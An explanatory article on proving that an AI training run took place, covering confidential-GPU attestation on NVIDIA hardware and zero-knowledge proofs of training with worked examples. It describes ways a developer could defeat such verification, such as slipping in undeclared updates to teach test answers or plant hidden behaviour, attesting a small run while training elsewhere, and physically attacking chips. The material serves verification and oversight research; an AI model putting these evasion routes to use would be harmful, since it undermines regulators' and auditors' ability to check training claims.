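# Trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs for attesting that an AI training run took place

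## What would it take to show that a training run took place?

Training attestation is evidence, checkable by an outsider, that a stated training computation took place and produced a stated AI model. Developers may need it when someone has reason to doubt their account of how they built a model and they do not want to hand over their data or the model. Researchers have pursued two main approaches. In one, training runs on chips that can shield a program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of which software they loaded. In the other, the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neither approach is routine. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical tool existed for checking a trainer's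 claims about a run, so regulators had to rely on trainers' own reports.

### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training sets those numbers. It starts from initial weights, usually random, and repeats the same step many times:

1. The training program takes a batch of examples from the dataset. For a language model these are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
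2. In the forward pass, the program runs the batch through the model and measures how far the model's predictions fall from the actual next tokens. That error is the loss.
3. In the backward pass, it works out for every weight how a small change would affect the loss. These quantities are the gradients.
4. The optimiser, an update rule, uses the gradients to produce new weights, and the next step starts from those.

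Most optimisers also keep a record of past gradients, called the optimiser state. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a step as a function f that takes the current weights θᵢ, the optimiser state sᵢ and the data batch dᵢ, and returns θᵢ₊₁ and sᵢ₊₁. In principle, the function, the starting state and the order of the batches determine the final weights. But GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, round after each addition and do not always add in the same order, so two runs of the same step can differ in the last digits. Someone who repeats a step to check it must either strictly control the order of additions or allow for small differences.

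A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state, together with the position in the data, from which training can resume. A checker can also load a checkpoint, re-run the steps that follow and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of the weights alone at about 810 gigabytes, and copies from 100 consecutive steps at 81 terabytes.

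The model in question is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and documented unusually well. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, eight to a server. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about two-fifths of its rated speed, training on all 16,384 takes 67 days. If each batch holds 16 million tokens, one pass through the corpus takes nearly a million steps.

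Developers have since gone well beyond this. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for Astra, its largest run to date (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs there, spread over several buildings and working as one machine, with about a million planned. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Before Astra came out, Epoch listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

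Runs of this size are often interrupted, because one faulty server can stop the whole job. Lee and colleagues report about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours of Muse Wonder training. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Each time, the trainer has to reload a checkpoint and may have to repeat some steps. Any record of the run has to account for these restarts, because a gap looks the same to an outsider whether a GPU failed or the trainer did something it wants to hide.

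### Four claims about a run

"We trained this model the way we said" bundles together several claims, and good evidence for one can leave the others wide open.

The claim about code is that a particular program ran with particular settings. Together they specify the model's architecture and the optimiser, as well as details such as the numerical precision and the random seed used to shuffle the data.

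The claim about data is that the batches came from a particular dataset. The trainer can show that a document was in the training data by pointing to one batch that contained it, but showing that a document was absent (the questions of a benchmark test, say) requires accounting for every batch. Liu and Sharma built their system to answer both kinds of query.

The claim about compute is that the run used a stated number of operations. Someone who has already confirmed the architecture and the amount of data can estimate this with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Meta's own figure. Evidence that training began correctly does not establish the total. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an opening proof covers one training step, so the claim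 about total compute depends on a running counter in the later proofs.

Finally, the trainer must show that nothing undeclared went into the training run. A trainer could run the declared code on the declared data at every reported step and still insert a few extra updates between steps, to teach the model the answers to a test or to plant a hidden behaviour. Some earlier methods look for statistical traces in the weights that show the model was trained on the declared data in the declared order. Liu and Sharma point out that the trainer may still have added something else even when all those traces are present.

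None of the four claims is about how the finished model behaves. If the data is bad, a run carried out exactly as stated produces a bad model with a valid attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, similarly points out that a trusted system can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Testing is still needed to find out whether a model is accurate or safe. Attestation can help a little by establishing that the model being tested is the one the stated run produced.

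### Who wants the evidence

Regulators are mainly interested in compute, because they have written it into rules. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both regimes relied on developers to report their own totals.

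Parties to a future treaty on AI would face the same difficulty with less goodwill. The paper compares their position with arms control, where nuclear inspectors audit stocks of material and visit sites, but the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification regime since it took effect in 1975. It argues that the technical means of verification must exist before negotiations start, because states will not design a treaty around a tool that nobody has built.

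Reviewers and readers who doubt a research result have to repeat an expensive training run to check it. Liu and Sharma count 60,000 submissions to a single machine-learning conference, ICLR, in 2026, and they want to move the burden of checking to the trainer. Reviewers and readers most need to know what data the run used, and above all that it included no undeclared updates, because a few training steps on the test questions can make a mediocre method look excellent.

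Customers have a different concern. Allen and colleagues describe the general case as a user who does not trust that an output came from the program the provider named, and they note that organisations have been suspected of running something else. A hospital or publisher that pays for a model trained only on licensed text is in much the same position, and it may not care how many operations the training took.

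### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The prover is the party making the claim about training, usually the trainer, and the verifier is the party checking it. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs use the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For the hash functions in current use, there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. If a trainer publishes the hash of its dataset before training, it cannot later substitute another dataset unnoticed. If the data is easy to guess, a verifier could identify it by hashing each guess and comparing the results. Provers prevent this by combining the data with a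 secret random number before hashing it.

If the trainer hashes the whole dataset at once, the verifier needs the entire dataset to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. To show later that an item belongs to the dataset, the trainer reveals the item and one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a billion items, this takes 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

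Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have a trainer publish the following value before training starts:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(W₀) )

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining strings end to end, the specification describes the training procedure, and W₀ is the initial weights. The resulting short string fixes the intended procedure, data and starting point. As training proceeds, the trainer adds a record of each step to a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Changing an early record would change every later link, so a trainer who publishes the chain during training cannot change the records afterwards.

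A valid digital signature establishes who vouched for a message. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. The verifier must still decide whether to believe the signer.

A trainer that produces every commitment itself can invent a complete and consistent set for runs that never happened, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call "phantom computations". Showing that a run took place therefore also requires evidence that connects the record to actual computation.

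### Trusted hardware and proofs

With trusted hardware, the chip provides the connection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner, and a confidential GPU is a GPU with a TEE. The chip holds a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer, and uses it to sign a message containing a hash of the software it loaded. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared training program. This method adds comparatively little computation because the GPU still does its ordinary arithmetic. But the verifier has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and guarded its keys, and that the owner, who has physical access to the machine, hasn't compromised the chip.

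A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) does not require trusting a chip maker. The prover expresses the claim "these final weights result from running this algorithm on this committed data" as a very large system of equations, then produces a short proof that it holds a solution. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments without seeing the data or the weights. As Allen and colleagues explain, checking such a proof typically takes much less computing than repeating the training, and a forgery has only a negligible chance of passing as long as the cryptography holds. However, the prover must do far more computing than the training itself required.

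### Runs on other machines

Either method can show that a particular computation took place but not, by itself, that no other computation did. A signature from one GPU provides no evidence about other GPUs, and a proof of one run remains valid even if the trainer carried out ten more. A complete chain of steps from initial to final weights can in principle support the claim that nothing undeclared went into the attested model, but it covers only that model's history, not what the company's other computers did.

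The simplest way to mislead a verifier is to attest a modest run and conduct a bigger one elsewhere. A trainer could also do months of unreported training first and present the result as its starting point, since a commitment to the initial weights fixes them but does not show that they were random. A verifier can prevent this by requiring the trainer to generate the initial weights from a public random seed. It is harder to deal with a trainer that uses an undeclared model to write the training text for the declared one, because much of the computation behind the final product then goes uncounted. A company could also attest one model and sell another, which a verifier would catch only by comparing the weights in use with the committed ones.

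Ruling out other runs requires an inventory of the relevant chips and an account of what each one was doing. Attestation could provide that account for declared machines, but it cannot find undeclared ones. Arms control has faced the same problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recount, states declare their industrial facilities and inspectors routinely visit them. The treaty also has a challenge mechanism for suspicions that routine inspections do not settle, but no state has ever used it.

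## How does a confidential GPU attest a training job?

Chip makers developed trusted execution environments mainly for customers who rent computers and do not want the owner to see their data. NVIDIA brought them to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Before sending anything secret, a customer checks signed evidence from the rented machine, a process called remote attestation. A trainer can reuse this process to support a claim about a training run. It is not perfectly suited to this use, because the trainer may own the machines and may be the party the verifier distrusts.

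A confidential GPU cannot attest a training job alone. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together the H100's security design from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic. They explain that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the server's CPU. A virtual machine is a computer that runs as software on a physical server, with its own operating system. In a confidential one, the CPU encrypts the memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

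### From the factory to the first training step

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Only a security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its GPUs. Five certificates link the key that signs the evidence to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate so that nobody can swap in a fake one.

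When the GPU powers up, several small processors inside it start in turn. Under a process called secure boot, each one runs its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, only if the firmware has a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU then combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

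On the CPU side, the host starts the confidential virtual machine. The CPU gives it its own memory-encryption key and hashes the firmware and operating system as they load, and these hashes are called the measurement. On Intel chips, a protected module puts the measurement into a report. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, then signs the report with a key that Intel has certified, and the signed message is called the quote. Intel's and AMD's formats both leave 64 bytes for the virtual machine to fill, typically with a random number from the verifier or the hash of a newly generated public key.

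The host then hands the GPU over to the virtual machine. The driver there and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone listening in. They use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100. Data for the GPU has to cross PCIe, a connection inside the server where the owner could attach a device to read or change the data. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared memory area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The encryption includes a running count, so the receiver rejects a message that someone recorded and sent again.

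Data inside the GPU is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute with it. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not documented what each of them does.

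To attest a GPU, the verifier first supplies a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU includes the nonce in its report, so the trainer cannot reuse an old report from when the machine was in a better state. The report also contains 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. The verifier checks the certificates, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any are no longer valid, and downloads NVIDIA's signed list of correct hashes for the GPU's driver and firmware. If any hash differs from the list, the GPU fails. If it passes, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a ready state and training can start.

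The verifier checks the CPU's quote in much the same way, using certificates from Intel or AMD. But neither company can supply the correct hash for a virtual machine that the trainer built. For a matching hash to mean much, a verifier who distrusts the trainer has to inspect that software and compute the hash independently.

In the set-up Gu and colleagues examined, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine. This suits a customer who controls the virtual machine and distrusts its host. An outside verifier needs either to see the GPU report as well as the quote, or to confirm from the measurement that the virtual machine contains a trustworthy checker. It also needs evidence that the CPU and GPU are working together, since a real quote and a real GPU report could come from different servers. Intel describes the CPU and GPU as independent environments that required attestation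 from two services, and has worked with NVIDIA on a single check covering both.

The last step is to release keys. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, an agent in the virtual machine sends the evidence to a key broker, a service that runs elsewhere. The broker has an attestation service check the evidence against known-good values and a security policy. If the evidence passes, the broker returns a token, which the agent exchanges for a key that decrypts a model inside protected memory. In a training job, the key could unlock the dataset instead, so the data's owner knows that only the approved program can read it. The broker could also release a signing key, which the program would use to sign a record of the run.

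### What the quote covers

A quote describes what the machine loaded at launch, so the launch measurement stays the same if someone logs in to the virtual machine an hour later.

Many data centres run their programs through Kubernetes, a system for managing software across servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and take full control of it. A cloud customer would worry that the administrator could steal data. In training attestation, the administrator may work for the trainer and could edit the weights by hand while the quote remained valid. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) aims to close this gap.

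EnclaveX adds a module to the virtual machine's operating system. The launch measurement covers this module, so a verifier can tell that it is present. After the CPU and GPU pass attestation, a separate service running in its own trusted execution environment issues the module a signing key. The module hashes the AI program and signs the result, and the service releases secrets to the program only if the hash matches the user's policy. An administrator who logs in does not receive those secrets, and EnclaveX disables the functions for copying memory out of the virtual machine.

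Over 100 trials, attesting the CPU and an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the program added about 0.015 seconds. That is fast enough to repeat after every restart, even in a run that stops twice an hour. However, the server had a pre-production Intel chip whose quotes Intel's library could not verify, so Schambach and colleagues skipped that check. They also skipped the GPU measurements that their verification software did not recognise, and installed the module's signing key by hand. The program they attested only exited, and their other tests measured how fast a model answered requests, so EnclaveX has not yet demonstrated an attested training job.

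Even a measured program may load more code after it starts. Developers usually write training programs in Python, and the Python interpreter reads them from text files, so a hash of the interpreter alone would reveal nothing about the training. The measurement has to cover every script and setting, and the virtual machine has to refuse logins and any unmeasured code. An attested program can also have bugs that someone exploits later, and NVIDIA says its design does not protect against such vulnerabilities.

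The GPU's report cannot fill this gap, because its hashes cover firmware and settings, not the routines that do the training arithmetic. Those routines come from the virtual machine. If it sends the wrong ones, a genuine GPU will run them and its report will still be valid.

Attestation also does not reveal what the inputs contain. Someone still has to check whether the hashed dataset consists of licensed books or benchmark answers. If the trainer will not let anyone see the data, a second attested program could search it and sign its findings.

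The fused key identifies a chip, but neither the quote nor the GPU report shows which building the chip is in or who has access to it. This matters because NVIDIA promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as reading the traffic on the PCIe or memory connections, but not against sophisticated ones (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Researchers with physical access to servers have since forged quotes.

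### A signed record of the run

A large training run lasts for weeks or months after the quote, so the program has to keep a record as it goes. *Atlas*, proposed by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) at Intel Labs, records a model's history as a series of transformations, such as cleaning a dataset, training on it and evaluating the result. Each transformation runs in a trusted execution environment. A client program alongside it hashes its inputs and outputs, then signs a statement containing those hashes and a description of the system, using a key from inside the trusted execution environment.

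Every statement also includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to the original data. The statements go into an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. The verifier first checks the signatures and hashes, then the evidence about the hardware and software, and then as much of the history as its policy requires.

A trainer could apply the same method to each interval between two checkpoints. If Cₖ is the k-th checkpoint, the record rₖ for the interval that ends with it could take this form:

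rₖ = Sign( H(program) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ steps so far ‖ H(Cₖ₋₁) ‖ H(Cₖ) ‖ H(rₖ₋₁) )

The hash of the public key goes into the quote's 64 free bytes. This ties the signatures to the measured program if the private key never leaves the virtual machine. The verifier hashes the final model, or has an attested program do so, and compares the result with the last record. The verifier then follows the records back to the initial weights, which the program should have generated from a public random seed.

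This supports all four claims a trainer may need to make. The program's hash shows which code ran. The program can check each batch against the dataset's Merkle root before using it, and it can count the steps to give the total compute. Undeclared updates would break the chain. For example, a trainer might stop the run, train the model further on test questions and save the altered weights over the checkpoint. When the program restarts, it hashes the file, finds that the hash does not match the last record and stops. An ordinary restart after a hardware fault passes the same check.

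The trainer could still restart several times from one checkpoint and keep the best continuation, because each would have a valid chain. A public log would expose this if the program had to enter each record in it before training further.

A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, would need 2,048 virtual machines with eight GPUs each, and every virtual machine would have its own quote. Each machine could hash its part of the checkpoint, and a Merkle root could combine the hashes. The machines would also have to attest to one another, since a single unattested machine could feed false gradients to the rest. NVIDIA's design leaves network connections between programs unprotected, so the training software has to set up its own encrypted channels.

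Atlas has run only on a far smaller scale. Spoczynski and colleagues used it while fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a search-ranking model built on base models of about two billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas. The prototype attested the CPU side through Intel TDX and left GPU attestation for future work. EnclaveX attests a GPU but keeps no record of training, so a full demonstration would have to combine the two systems.

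Atlas assumes that a model's producer may cheat, which suits a verifier who doubts the trainer. But it leaves physical attacks on the hardware out of its threat model, and a trainer that owns its servers is well placed to carry them out.

### NVIDIA's confidential modes by generation

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange gradients and intermediate results. Inside a server, this traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Its protection depends on the hardware generation.

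| Mode | GPUs in one protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one Hopper GPU. Protected PCIe mode later let it use all eight GPUs in a server, along with the four switch chips that connect them. In this mode, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance and extended attestation to the switches. Gu and colleagues warn that someone able to intercept NVLink traffic might read it or tamper with it. An owner who altered gradients in transit between GPUs would change the training, but the attestation measurements would stay the same.

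Blackwell, the next generation, closes this gap by encrypting NVLink. NVIDIA supports the mode on its eight-GPU B200 and B300 systems. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it affects some software. The switches can no longer send one message to several GPUs at once, so programs that rely on this need another method. Some tools for diagnosing slow programs also stop working, because they could leak protected data.

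Blackwell is also meant to encrypt the PCIe connection directly and eliminate bounce buffers, which requires support from the CPU, the GPU and the software. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations, and Linux gained initial support for direct encryption only in February 2026. Bounce buffers add delay, but the data in them is encrypted.

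Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. When NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform with this protection. NVIDIA also makes the Vera CPUs, so the CPU evidence no longer comes from a separate company, Intel or AMD. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,390 of these racks, compared with 12,500 eight-GPU servers. Traffic between racks would still need separate protection.

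Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that NVIDIA launched a version for frontier developers, called Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. It lets developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers that belong to someone else. The developer operates and verifies the environment and does not have to trust the infrastructure provider. A regulator, however, would be examining the developer, so the attested software would have to restrict the developer as well as the provider to be useful.

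### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is every piece of hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For an attested training job on NVIDIA GPUs, it includes:

- the GPUs, with their fused keys, memory and firmware, and in Protected PCIe mode also the switches and the unencrypted NVLink connections
- the CPU and its firmware, together with Intel's TDX module and quoting enclave or AMD's equivalents
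- everything in the virtual machine that can affect training, including the operating system, NVIDIA's driver, its CUDA software for running programs on GPUs, the machine-learning framework and the training program
- the companies' systems for issuing and cancelling certificates and for publishing correct hashes
- the key broker and attestation service, if the job depends on keys that they release.

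The trusted computing base excludes the host's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines and the staff who administer them. The guarantee is supposed to hold even if all of them are hostile.

The virtual machine is a particularly exposed part of the trusted computing base because it controls the GPU and holds the code and data before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's designs.

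Outsiders cannot inspect much of the rest, because NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools but not of the GPU firmware or most of CUDA. Gu and colleagues found that when the driver sends management commands to an H100, it encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. A hostile host could repeat, reorder or skip commands by changing the markers that show which command comes next. The training routines travel by another path, through the closed CUDA software. Gu and colleagues could observe only parts of that path and recorded its security as unknown.

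## How does a zero-knowledge proof of training work?

A verifier can rely on a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the trainer's hardware. A faulty or tampered GPU can make an honest trainer's proof invalid, but it cannot make a false claim pass verification.

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) supports a statement of this form:

The prover knows a dataset D, initial weights W₀ and final weights W_T that match the public commitments c_D, c₀ and c_T and that satisfy W_T = Train(D, W₀).

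Train stands for the whole stated procedure, including the order of the batches and the number of steps, and the verifier knows it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models made of decision trees, sets out three requirements. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof (completeness), any prover that produces a valid proof must know a matching dataset and model (knowledge soundness), and the proof reveals nothing beyond the commitments (zero knowledge). Proving only that a matching dataset and model exist would be too weak, because countless files share any given hash, even though nobody can find two of them.

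The statement being proved takes the dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) points out that work on proofs of training generally assumes the dataset is authentic and leaves forged data out of its threat model.

Some papers use the term "zero-knowledge proof of training" for proofs of a different statement. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final model is close to the best possible fit to the data, and skips the steps that led there. This works for simple models with a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models, but it proves how committed weights perform on inputs that an auditor chose. It leaves out the backward pass and the optimiser, so the computation it needs does not grow with the number of training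 steps, but it cannot show that any training step took place.

### One training step as equations

Most proof systems compute in a finite field, which means they use whole numbers modulo a prime p. After every addition or multiplication, the prover divides by p and keeps the remainder. If p is 13, then 7 + 9 = 3. Real systems use a much larger prime, often of about 256 bits. Arithmetic in the field is exact, and the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

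Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, built one of the first proofs of training for neural networks. Their networks consist of layers of matrix multiplication separated by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With the simplest optimiser, a training step does the following in each layer:

- Forward pass: Z = XW, then A = ReLU(Z)
- Backward pass: G_Z = G_A where Z is positive and 0 elsewhere, then G_W = XᵀG_Z and G_X = G_ZWᵀ
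- Update: W′ = W − ηG_W

X is the layer's input, W its weights and A its output, which becomes the next layer's input. Each G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the quantity in its subscript. ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and η is the learning rate, which scales the update.

Weights and data are fractions, so the prover first multiplies them by a fixed power of two, such as 16, and rounds to whole numbers. This is called fixed-point arithmetic. A product of two scaled numbers contains the factor 16 twice, so the prover has to divide by 16 once. Field arithmetic cannot express division with rounding directly, so the prover supplies the answer and the verifier checks it. For a product of 300, the prover supplies the quotient 19 and the remainder −4, and the equation to check is 300 = 16 × 19 − 4. A separate check keeps the remainder between −8 and 7, since otherwise the prover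 could choose any quotient.

ReLU poses a similar problem because a field has no positive or negative numbers, so the prover also supplies the bits of each number. With four bits worth 1, 2, 4 and −8, the number −3 has the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The last bit, s, gives the sign, and ReLU becomes the equation A = (1 − s)Z. It also determines which gradients pass through ReLU in the backward pass. The proof includes the equation b(b − 1) = 0 for each bit b, which forces b to be 0 or 1.

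Language models also use functions with no such simple formula, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. A prover can handle these with a lookup argument, a proof that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. Li and Fan (2025) do this for softmax in SUMMER, a proof of training for recurrent networks. These are an older kind of model that reads a sequence one item at a time.

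The prover commits to the weights, the batch, the gradients and the extra bits before it learns how the verifier will test them. The rest of the proof shows that the committed numbers satisfy the equations.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a training step. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without repeating it in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where a semicolon starts a new row:

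A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies it by B and then by A. It separately multiplies r by C:

- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The results match. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, Cr would be (63, 145), and the verifier would reject the claim.

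A prover that knew r in advance could cheat. With r = (1, 2), the false product [21 21; 43 50] also gives (63, 143), because the errors in the first row cancel out. The verifier must therefore choose r after the prover has committed to C. If the verifier draws each entry of r at random from the whole field, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. The check also takes far fewer multiplications than computing the product by the usual method, 3 × 10⁸ instead of 10¹² for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns.

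Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see the matrices, which would reveal the data and the weights. zkDL uses a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which works on committed matrices. The verifier asks for a randomly weighted sum of the entries of C. For example, it may weight the rows by (−1, 2) and the columns by (−2, 3). The row weights combine the rows of A into (5, 6), and the column weights combine the columns of B into (8, 10), so if C is the correct product, the answer is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

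To support this answer, the prover sends a polynomial that equals the first term of the sum at t = 0 and the second term at t = 1:

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 2t² + 18t + 40

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random point, say t = 4, where g is 144. The mixture of A should then be 9 and the mixture of B should be 16, which multiply to 144. The prover shows from its commitments that 9 and 16 are right. If C contained the false entry 51, the mixture of C would be 106, and the prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the verifier would miss the false entry with probability at most 2/p.

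Each round halves the number of terms, so larger matrices need more rounds. A sum of 16,384 terms takes 14. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), which contains a computer-checked proof of the method, gives the chance that a false claim passes as the number of rounds times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the field. For the 14-round example, that is 28/p, which is negligible for a 256-bit prime. Zero-knowledge versions add random masks so that the prover's messages reveal nothing about the matrices.

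The prover can produce the proof without exchanging live messages with the verifier. Under the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover hashes its messages so far and uses the result as the next random challenge. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

The last step of sumcheck needs a commitment from which the prover can reveal a single mixture of the entries. zkDL builds on Pedersen commitments, which have this form for a list of numbers S₀, S₁ and so on:

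com = hᵏ · g₀^S₀ · g₁^S₁ · …

The bases h, g₀, g₁ and so on are public elements of a mathematical group such as an elliptic curve, and k is a secret random number that hides the list. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two lists. This is convenient for the update, which only subtracts a multiple of the gradients from the weights.

### From one step to a whole run

Each step's proof links two commitments, one to the weights before the step and one to the weights after it. The next step must start from the second commitment, so the verifier can follow the chain from c₀ to c_T. But for a run of a million steps, the verifier would have to check a million proofs.

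*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen, in which the prover produces a new proof after every training iteration. Each proof covers both the latest update and the validity of the previous proof, so the newest one covers the whole run so far and the verifier can discard the rest. For a network with 10 million weights, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to verify, no matter how many iterations came before. However, the prover needs many minutes for each iteration.

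zkDL proves many steps together. The prover has already committed to the numbers on both sides of every ReLU, so each layer of each step becomes a separate claim, and the proof no longer has to follow the order of training. The prover stacks matrices of the same shape from different layers and steps, and runs one sumcheck over the whole stack. Stacking 1,024 products adds ten rounds to a single proof, instead of requiring 1,024 proofs.

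Kaizen suits a run of uncertain length because the number of iterations need not be fixed in advance, and the trainer has a valid proof wherever the run stops. However, the trainer must do extra work at each iteration to prove that the previous proof was valid. In zkDL, the prover and verifier agree on the number of steps beforehand, and the prover must keep the intermediate values of every step in a stack until it has proved them. For a large model, this would take an enormous amount of storage. A trainer could use both ideas by stacking the steps between consecutive checkpoints and then combining the resulting proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that provers can fold the proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run, and SUMMER does so with Merkle trees.

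### Why rounding breaks the exact check

GPUs usually train in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and one entry of a matrix product is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Freivalds' check would reject both results because the exact answer is 100.8, even though the computer worked correctly each time.

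Allowing a small difference does not help, because "small" has no meaning in a finite field. In tenths, the computer's 1,010 differs from the exact 1,008 by only 2. But the check multiplies this difference by a random number as large as p and keeps the remainder, so the result can land anywhere in the field, and a rounding error looks the same as a large lie. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic mismatch between proof systems and numerical work.

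### Fixed-point training

One solution is to train the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof uses. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order, and rounding happens only at specified points, where the proof checks the remainder. zkDL and SUMMER take this approach.

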